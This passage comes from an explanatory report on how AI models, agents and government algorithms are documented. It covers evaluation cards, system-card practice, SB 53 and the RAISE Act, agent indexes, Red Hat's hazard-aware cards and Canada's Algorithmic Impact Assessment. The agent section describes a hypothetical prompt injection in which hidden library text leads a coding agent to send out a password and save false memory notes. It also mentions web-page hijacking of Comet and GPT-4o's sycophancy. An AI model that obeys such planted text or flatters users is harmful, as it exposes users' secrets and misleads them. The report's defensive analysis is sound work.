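A more ambitious response is to collect public results and put them into one format. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what should accompany a test result. The researchers were wary of giving companies another form to complete because few had adopted earlier ones, so they built software that fills in as much as it can.

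The software combines descriptions of benchmarks (standard tests), a shared database of test results, and basic facts about models, such as release dates. Its most useful feature is that it replaces a bare score with five levels of detail: the family of related tests, the collection in which the result appears, the particular benchmark, the part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule.

For example, someone might read that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The software traces this score to the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the advanced mathematics section of a version called MATH-500, and labels it as a measure of accuracy. A score on a different section would have a different path, so readers would not confuse the two. The software also matches "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which can be names for the same model.

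Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, with the following findings:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Basic settings supplied when a developer and an outsider reported the same test | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
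| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |
| Fields completed for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

The basic settings include the wording of the prompt and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Developers supplied none of these settings in the paired reports, even though they know them better than anyone.

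The 51.9% figure shows that repeating a test often gives a noticeably different result, but it comes from the small minority of results that more than one organisation reported, and those may be from unusually popular or disputed tests. A missing setting isn't always the developer's fault. The database depends on contributors and automatic conversion, so a setting explained on page 170 of a system card could count as missing because nobody had entered it.

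The project is better at exposing gaps in the record than at filling them. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions that the software cannot recover because they rarely leave a public trace, such as trial runs and commitments made before testing. An AI model writes the benchmark descriptions, which is another possible source of error despite a check for factual consistency.

### STREAM and outside testing

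STREAM, a reporting standard released in August 2025, is meant to help people write system cards. It initially covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template with examples of good answers. Companies are supposed to explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability and how they interpreted the results. Doing this properly would answer much of Mowshowitz's complaint about CB-2.

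STREAM's narrow scope is a strength, because its designers could ask precise questions about one kind of test. But the template would need changes before it could be used for cyberattacks, or for experiments in which people attempt a task with a model's help. STREAM is also voluntary, and a company can follow it perfectly while choosing an easy test.

Neither STREAM nor Evaluation Cards can establish that a company's account is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone will never be enough, partly because companies have good reasons to keep some security details confidential. They want independent auditors to examine private records, interview staff and assess the company as a whole. Brundage works for AVERI, which promotes such audits, so the conclusion is unsurprising, but the paper's comparison with financial accounts is fair.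 The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible.

Today's outside tests are more limited, but they can still change a product before release. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a biosecurity organisation describes testing several versions of the model with different safeguards. One early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. (Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.)

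SecureBio had only 18 days between gaining access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November, and OpenAI released the model four days after the final report. A tester on this schedule can catch a serious fault but would struggle to repeat a long study on each new configuration.

### Late cards and missing cards

Two releases in spring 2025 drew attention to the timing of these documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March but did not publish a model card until 16 April. Google said the release was experimental, but people had been using the model for three weeks without the document meant to describe its limits.

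On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without publishing a new system card. The new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that the company had not tested specifically for this kind of flattery before release, and that it had expected the change to be too subtle to need an announcement.

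The GPT-4o case is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse documentation. The existing card would have remained accurate about many basic facts, such as the model's developer and the kinds of input it accepted, but the model's personality changed more than the people in charge realised. A rule that developers update the card whenever they consider a change important would probably have failed here.

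### Full cards, appendices and addenda in 2026

Anthropic has mostly written a complete card for each new model. It published a *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, one for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Including the cards for versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, it published at least five in five months. Each can be read on its own, but much of the content is similar across cards. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of the 5.2 card and those of earlier cards.

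OpenAI more often documents a new model in an addendum to an existing document. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a specialised model for the life sciences. When it revised two other models, it published a separate update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The table shows how it documented a series of releases in less than 11 weeks.

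| Date in 2026 | Release | Form of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full card |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card |
| 29 September | Dots, an always-on agent product | Appendix to the Astra card |
| 7 October | New versions of Sol and Luna | Separate update |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum |
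| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Full card |

An addendum can still contain a lot of new testing. The Terra addendum has its own sections on harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, health, factual errors and alignment, and uses many of the same headings as the Astra card. The Rosalind addendum, much like a profile, adds tests of medicinal chemistry and genomics, which matter more to its users.

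A reader may need several documents to understand one model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), for example, describes GPT-5.2's safeguards as "largely the same" as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A reader who wants the full account has to read those two cards as well and work out which parts still apply.

The older document may also change in the meantime. By 29 September the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card had six entries. Some added other products, one corrected the HealthBench results, and another qualified the claims about alignment. OpenAI had advertised on its launch page that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

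Anthropic revises its cards too. Two days after releasing Fable 5, it corrected several charts that had labelled the model "Mythos". The error mattered because the two products have different safeguards. It's good that companies correct their cards and list the corrections, but anyone who copies a result should record the date of the version they copied.

Some releases are not covered by any document. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful option. A customer could easily see "GPT-5.4" in the title and assume the card covered both.

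More frequent cards would only partly solve this. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because the surrounding software and users' behaviour change as well as the model. They recommend attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A system card could mark a result as valid only for a particular version with particular filters, so that readers could see which results had expired.

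### What California and New York require

California has required some of this information since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect. The law covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release a new model, these developers must publish a transparency report with basic information that could fit on one page: the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use, the company's website and a way to contact it.

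Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and each transparency report must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

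A company can satisfy the reporting requirement by including the information in a system card or model card. Anthropic says its compliance framework is designed to meet the law and other rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

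The law does little about the complaint that cards are hard to compare. It doesn't prescribe a list of tests, the conditions for running them or a common format for the results. It also doesn't require error rates for different groups of people, which were the central idea of the 2019 model card. A hospital could receive a compliant report that has no information about how the model handles patient records.

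A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but the law doesn't define the phrase. A new version that reaches a higher risk threshold would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the October revision of GPT-6 Sol and Luna does, and even less clear whether a change of personality like the one in GPT-4o would, because it could affect millions of users without making the model better at building weapons. OpenAI documented the October revision anyway, but a less forthcoming company could argue that a similar change did not count.

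Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The changes brought its publication requirements close to California's. New York will give companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

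OpenAI and Anthropic already publish far more than California requires, so the law matters most for companies that would prefer to publish late or not at all. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. A large developer that did the same now with a model above the computing threshold would risk a penalty.

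## AI agents: documenting products built from several components

AI companies increasingly sell agents, products that act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions. An agent might update sales records, order groceries or fix a bug, choosing most of the steps itself. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, divides an agent into a model, a harness and an environment. The harness is the software that controls what the model can see and do. The environment is whatever the agent can reach, such as files, websites and other programs.

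A card for the model alone doesn't cover the rest of an agent. The model itself can only produce text, including requests such as "read this file". The harness, which is the software around the model, checks each request against the user's settings, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The harness also supplies standing instructions and any memory, often notes saved from earlier sessions. Many agents can also call outside services or pass work to other agents.

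### A coding agent with access to a company's files

Suppose a company lets a coding agent work in a folder that holds its software and a file with the password to a customer database. A programmer asks the agent to install a library from the internet, but an attacker has hidden a sentence in the library's instructions that tells AI tools to send any passwords to a certain web address. The model treats the sentence as part of the job and requests a command that sends the password. The harness runs the command without asking anyone, because the programmer has switched off approvals to save time.

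The attack worked because the password was in a folder the agent could read, the approvals were off and the internet connection was open. The model's developer could not have known any of this. The model card might report how often the model follows hidden instructions in tests, which is useful, but the company can't learn from it what an attacker would get. If the agent has a memory, the hidden text could also make it save a false note, such as "always run this script first", which would affect later sessions even after the programmer had deleted the library.

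*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits such risks. By default it can read files but must ask before it edits one or runs a command, and it can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Users can also restrict its network access. But they can turn on automatic approval, so two companies using the same model in the same product could face very different risks.

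*HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on simulated jobs and found that the safety ranking of the models could change substantially from one harness to another. A buyer who chose the model with the best safety scores could therefore end up with a less safe agent. A good harness can also make an agent safer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who used an automated search to find safer ways of arranging several agents and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety.

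The model still matters a great deal. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents and found that the same task could lead to harm under one harness but not another, especially with stronger models. But it also compared two models in the same harness, OpenAI's Codex, and found that attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points even though both models passed 97.2% of the ability tests. An agent's documentation therefore has to supplement the model's card rather than replace it.

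### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues, from Cambridge, MIT and several other universities, studied what companies had published about their agents by the end of 2025. They used AI search tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue goals that take several steps, change things as well as read them, and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and show evidence of importance, such as at least 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool but included Claude Code because people can also use it for other work.

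The final list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 business platforms, most of which let customers build their own agents. The researchers recorded 45 fields in six categories for each product.

| Category | Examples of fields | Part of the entry for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Product overview | Release date, price, advertised use | Coding agent, first released in February 2025 |
| Company and accountability | Legal entity, safety framework, standards | Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy |
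| Technical capabilities | Model, tools, memory | Any Claude model, with access to files and commands |
| Autonomy and control | Approvals, monitoring, emergency stop | Asks before editing files, and users can stop it at any time |
| Ecosystem interaction | How the agent identifies itself, links to other software | Named web identifiers, but no fixed internet addresses |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | Safeguards, tests, known incidents | Optional isolation from the network, and one known incident, a cyber espionage campaign |

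Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public sources and invited the companies to correct them. Only four companies responded with substantive comments. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when a field was irrelevant. These labels are clearer than a blank field, but "None found" could still mean either that a company kept a test private or that it never ran one.

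Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Elsewhere they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, and their entry for Claude Code refers to a model's system card, the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents.

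Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers could document outside testing for only three. Nine agents had published scores on tests of ability. The researchers looked for information in eight safety fields per agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Business platforms had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

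The more autonomous agents were not better documented. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, carries out tasks from start to finish without asking for approval. The researchers found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent, even though outsiders had shown in 2025 that instructions on a malicious web page could hijack it. Four other agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, had no documented way for users to stop them.

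The Index measures what companies publish, so an agent with an empty entry could still be safe. It also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and some of its counts are probably out of date. For example, OpenAI has since published a system card appendix on its agent product Dots. The Index's template is also changing quickly. The 2024 edition covered 67 agents. The 2025 edition kept only nine of the 2024 fields unchanged and added 16 new ones, which makes it hard to tell whether companies are becoming more open.

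Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse documentation. The companies building agents could attach a document about the model and describe only what they had added, as IBM's researchers had proposed for FactSheets.

### A system card with a record of hazards

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for those additions. All five researchers work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses. They argue that most system cards concentrate on the model and neglect the rest of the system, including who can log in, what the system records and how long it keeps those records. They write that when an assistant searches a company's documents, the risk often depends more on access to the document database than on the model. If private data leaks, a full description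 of the system could help staff trace the leak to stored copies of old conversations, for example, instead of blaming the model.

The "Hazard-Aware System Card" begins with a blueprint of the system, showing its components, the flow of data between them and the version of each model. A log then lists the hazards that the company found before release, with the probability of each and the safeguards against it. The card also lists the security flaws and safety hazards that the company has fixed in the current version, and a change log covers earlier releases.

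This list of fixes borrows from software security, where publicly known flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want similar numbers for AI safety hazards, such as ASH-2025-0023. No central body assigns these, so each company would number its own hazards for now. They admit this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

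The worked example is an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, makes a separate safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names, and instructs the chatbot to refer such questions to a medical professional. It then publishes version 1.3 of the system card, which lists the new hazard, both changes and the date. The company doesn't change the main model, so the model card would stay the same.

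Sidhpurwala and colleagues also respond to likely objections. To avoid helping attackers, they would publish the design and the general hazards but share exact methods of attack only with trusted parties. To save work, they would have software generate the card for each new release, but people would still have to think of the hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many hazard logs would probably be incomplete at first.

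The template also makes the "agentic architecture" entry optional, although a coding agent's tools and permissions are among the most important things to describe. A version for agents should make that entry compulsory.

### Red Hat's own cards

Red Hat has adopted the general idea, and there is no sign that any other company has. By June 2026 it had listed system cards for seven products. Red Hat's *Security beyond the model* announced the first card, which was for a support chatbot called Ask Red Hat.

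Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) for that chatbot is short and unusually frank. It names the main model and the filter model, reproduces the chatbot's standing instructions, and warns that the main model "has not undergone any safety alignment". It also lists dated fixes from April to November 2025. However, the list uses Red Hat's own numbering instead of the proposed ASH numbers, and many entries describe only the repair. For example, one entry records that Red Hat upgraded the filter to version 3.3 but doesn't explain what had gone wrong. The card gives no probabilities for hazards.

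Other cards follow the proposal less closely. Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2025) for OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant for people who manage computer clusters, links to the company's security notices instead of listing fixes. Because customers choose the model, the card refers them to each provider's model card for details of the model's training data. Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) for a command-line assistant that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also has no list of fixes, and links to Google's model card.

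These are reasonable uses of existing documents, but neither card shows how well the format would work for an agent that can edit files or spend money. Ask Red Hat searches for information, and OpenShift Lightspeed can read a cluster's settings but not change them.

### Are a model card and ordinary security records enough?

A sceptic could argue that agents don't need another document, because model cards already describe the model and software companies already publish security flaws. A case from Red Hat supports this view. On 30 January 2026 the company issued a critical security notice, *RHSA 2026:1610* (2026), for its product OpenShift Lightspeed. A flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, could let an attacker run code. The notice identified the component, the CVE number and the fixed release. The product's system card, published in November 2025, lists LangChain as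 a component, but Red Hat reports flaws in the notices, so a customer who read only the card would have missed this one.

Security records have a narrow purpose, though. Red Hat, for example, does not classify AI safety issues, such as harmful content, as security vulnerabilities. In the health chatbot example, nobody broke into the system or stole data, so the incident would not belong in a security notice. It would not appear on the model card either, because the repair did not change the model.

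The stolen password shows another limit. The danger came from the combination of settings, so every program involved could have worked as designed, leaving no defect to report. Most of the details that would reveal the danger, such as which folders the agent can read and when it asks for approval, are not flaws.

The sceptic is therefore right about known flaws in individual components. Copying them into a system card by hand would only create a second record that could go out of date. An assistant that can only search public documents may need no more than a model card, security notices and a good manual. An agent that can change things also needs a description of its permissions, tests of the assembled product and a record of safety failures. A company could put these in its ordinary product documentation. Red Hat presents its system cards as companions to security documentation.

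### Who should write the document

When one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, it can describe and test most of the product itself. HubSpot's Breeze is harder to document because HubSpot provides templates for building business agents, OpenAI supplies the models, and customers decide what each agent does. An agent can ask for approval while a customer is designing it, then run unsupervised whenever a record changes. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product that neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls.

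*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why users often do not learn about risks. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential, or may not know they have created it. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so no supplier could have reported them in advance. Stricter disclosure rules would help only where a supplier already knows about the risk.

The separation between suppliers matters most when someone has to explain a decision. In an example from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), one company supplies a general-purpose model, another uses it to build hiring software, and a human resources department runs the software. Under EU law, the department must be able to explain the main elements of its decision to a rejected applicant. It gets its instructions from the software company, which depends on what the model's developer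 discloses.

NIST's draft standard does not cover whole systems, so it does not settle who should describe them. A sensible approach is for each company to document the part it controls, and for the company that assembles the agent to write the main document.

| Who writes it | What to document for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The model's developer | Model version, known weaknesses, resistance to hidden instructions |
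| The company that builds the agent | Tools, default permissions, memory, tests of the model and harness together, hazards fixed |
| The company that uses the agent | Folders and accounts it can reach, approval settings, connected services, the person responsible |
| Suppliers of outside services | What data they receive and keep, and changes to the service |

The builder should write the main document because the builder can test the model and harness together before selling the product. A company that assembles its own agent from a bought model also takes on the builder's job. When a supplier refuses to answer a question, the builder should record the refusal so readers don't take a blank field to mean there is no risk.

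*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model developers can't foresee every risk from a particular set of tools, but argues that they are best placed to deal with some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data. It would be wasteful for every product builder to create its own safeguard against that.

Companies that use agents have their own reasons to keep records. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) almost all wanted a register of their organisation's agents, showing each one's owner and whether it is active. They also wanted a card for each agent listing its connected tools, its level of autonomy and evidence that it has only the access it needs. An agent that inherits all of an employee's permissions may be able to open payroll files even though its job is to fix a website.

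An agent may also work with other agents, which are harder to document because nobody may know in advance which ones it will use. One partial solution is Agent2Agent, an open standard supported by six of the 30 products in the Index. Each agent publishes a file, confusingly also called an "agent card", that lists its skills and explains how to connect to it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) warns that a digital signature on this file can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. A correctly signed card could still exaggerate the agent's abilities or contain hidden instructions for the agents that read it.

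Each company also needs to know when another company's changes have made its document out of date. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, the standing instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them changes. These are also good times to update the document, but the company using an agent may not see all of these changes. HubSpot's platform, for example, selects the model automatically, so a customer's test results could become outdated without the customer changing anything.

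## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: scoring a particular use

The Canadian government requires its departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The answers add up to a score that determines which safeguards the department needs, such as an outside review or a human who makes the final decision. The assessment covers one use in one government programme, whereas a model card describes a model whatever its use.

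The form supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, maintains both.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, about 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces are exempt. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

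The directive is about "administrative decisions", meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a benefit, admitting someone to Canada or hiring a public servant. It applies even if the software doesn't use AI or an officer makes the final decision. A tool that only summarises an applicant's file for the officer is covered, but one that calculates a fee from published prices is not, because it replaces no human judgment. Pilots are covered if they affect real people, but experiments on sample data are not.

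### What the questionnaire covers

The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce the risk. In the table, the number of questions and maximum points for each area come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The sample questions paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

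| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the project attract intense public scrutiny or frequent lawsuits? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a manual alternative if the system fails for a long time? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm be a trade secret? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, immigration, employment or policing? |
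| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the effects of the decision reversible? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did the department consult the people most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can people challenge the decision? |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

Many questions are multiple choice, with a box for an explanation. For example, a department must choose whether a decision's effects will be brief, last for months, last for years or be perpetual, and then justify its choice. A reader who disagrees with the score can at least see how the department arrived at it.

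The wording of many questions depends on the stage of the project. During design, the department states whether it will test the system on people with various disabilities. Before launch, it states whether it has done so and what differences it found.

The questionnaire is long but contains little about accuracy. Departments have to say whether they compared performance across age, race, language and other characteristics, but the form has no field for an overall error rate, so they can complete it without reporting one.

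The instructions also tell departments that don't know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option. This is sensible for mitigation questions, since nobody should get credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but it is a mistake for risk questions, because a team can lower its risk score by investigating less.

### From answers to an impact level

The points from the risk questions make up the raw impact score, and the points from the mitigation questions make up the mitigation score. A department with a high enough mitigation score gets a 15% reduction in its raw score:

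current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 80% of the maximum or more

To qualify, a department needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more. Lower scores earn no partial credit. The current score, as a percentage of the 169 available risk points, then determines which of four impact levels applies.

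The next table lists the main duties at each level in the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so some details may have changed.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Public notice | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None | None | None |
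| II: moderate | 26–50% | One expert | The system may decide alone | Plain-language notice | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | One expert | A human must decide | Notice and a description of the system | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two experts | A human must decide | Notice and a description of the system | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

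A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

### Three worked examples

The following hypothetical projects show when mitigation makes a difference.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
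| Raw score | 92 | 92 | 110 |
| Level before any deduction | III (54%) | III (54%) | III (65%) |
| Mitigation score | 64 (83%) | 61 (79%) | 64 (83%) |
| Current score | 92 × 0.85 = 78.2 | 92 | 110 × 0.85 = 93.5 |
| Final level | II (46%) | III (54%) | III (55%) |

Project A moves down a level. Project B has the same risks, but its mitigation score is just below the threshold, so it gets no deduction. Project C gets the deduction, but its raw score is too high for the deduction to change its level. Around the boundary between Levels II and III, the deduction lowers the level only for projects with raw scores of roughly 86 to 99.

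Because Project A has three extra mitigation points, the 2023 rules let its software make decisions alone, without approval from the head of the department. Project B needs both a human decision-maker and approval. The mitigation questions cover useful safeguards, such as audit trails, privacy and consultation, but it seems odd that doing well on these can exempt a department from needing a human decision-maker. An audit trail mostly helps someone appeal after a bad decision, while a human decision-maker might prevent it.

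Because the assessment adds up unrelated risks, a harmful decision based on simple data could also get a lower level than most people would expect. The impact and decision areas are together worth 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a project with the worst possible answers in both would be only at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. This case is extreme, since a real project would get some points for its data and software, but the data questions are still worth more than the impact questions.

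The assessment also has no score at which a project must stop. Even a Level IV system can go ahead if ministers approve it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime.

### Why the same software gets different scores

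Two departments might use the same software to summarise application files for officials, one for export permits and the other for disability benefits. Because the software is identical, both might get 15 points for the system and algorithm areas.

Their other answers would differ. The export department mostly handles information about businesses, and an applicant who loses a permit by mistake can probably get it back quickly. The benefits department handles medical records of applicants with disabilities, and a wrong refusal could leave someone without money for rent or treatment. If the export department gets 25 points in the remaining areas, its total is 40, or 24%, which is Level I. If the benefits department gets 80, its total is 95, or 56%, which is Level III.

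The difference is intentional. In Canadian administrative law, people are entitled to fairer procedures when a decision matters more to them, and the directive applies this principle to software. A single score for the tool would burden the export department with unnecessary safeguards, leave benefit applicants with too few, or both.

The system and algorithm areas account for at most 32 of the 169 risk points, or 19%. Some of the data questions, such as who collected the training data, are also about the software, but most of the score depends on things that only the department knows. The benefits department could copy the export department's description of the tool, but it would still have to write most of the assessment itself.

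Changing how a system is used can even determine whether a department needs an assessment. In the scope guide's examples, the directive covers a chatbot that officials use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs people to government websites. Both could run on the same language model.

Departments need some information from suppliers, who may prefer to keep it secret. The 2023 directive therefore requires the government to retain the right to access and test any proprietary system it uses and to let outsiders audit it. A private company that buys software would have to negotiate these rights itself.

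### Borrowing the form outside Canada

An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* is open-source under the MIT licence, so anyone can reuse the questionnaire. But a hospital or a foreign city would have to adapt the questions, which refer to Canadian security classifications, privacy records and accessibility standards.

Editing the questions also changes the scoring. Suppose a city deletes questions worth 20 risk points because they don't apply. The maximum falls from 169 to 149, so a project with 80 points rises from 47% to 54% and from Level II to Level III, even though the project hasn't changed. An organization that adapts the questions would have to reconsider the thresholds too.

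The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an earlier version of which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Raw scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable, and a reader needs to know which version a department used.

### What departments have published

Departments publish their results on the Open Government Portal, in English and French. They have assessed systems for a veterans' mental health benefit and for recognising proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, a travel app. Other assessments on the portal cover a border agency phone app that uses facial recognition and a project that analyses visitors' immigration records. The portal also shows that the Secretariat has had to complete its own form, for a staffing pilot with a tool called Knockri.

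Departments continue to publish assessments. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (February 2026) covers a tool that summarises claims. GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (March 2026) covers an assistant for staff who handle problems with public servants' pay.

One completed form shows how light the requirements are for a low score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire, in which these scores also meant Level I. The department needed no peer review or public notice. The project was already at the lowest level, so the scoring rule gave the department no reason to do more mitigation.

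There seems to be no official total of published assessments, and it is hard to tell how many are missing. The government published its first public register of AI systems by November 2025. It compiled the register from the assessments, parliamentary answers, freedom-of-information requests and other records, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The register includes systems that don't need an assessment, so a missing assessment doesn't necessarily mean that rules were broken.

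### What the government's reviews found

The directive originally required a review every six months and now requires one every two years.

The Secretariat has used these reviews to fix several weaknesses in the form. After the third review, in April 2023, it added questions about a department's reasons for automating a decision and about the effects on people with disabilities. Officials have also revised the scoring, as Kaye (2024) describes in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

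The fourth review began in summer 2024. One of its goals was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests the Secretariat could not be sure departments were following the rules. Officials proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and confirm to the Secretariat that the system met the directive's requirements. They also wanted to end an exemption for parliamentary watchdogs, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

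The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would also have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time an official overrode the system once it was in use, then use these records to correct problems. The records are valuable because a form completed before launch can only predict what will go wrong. The same document would reduce transparency in one respect, by removing a duty to release the government's own source code.

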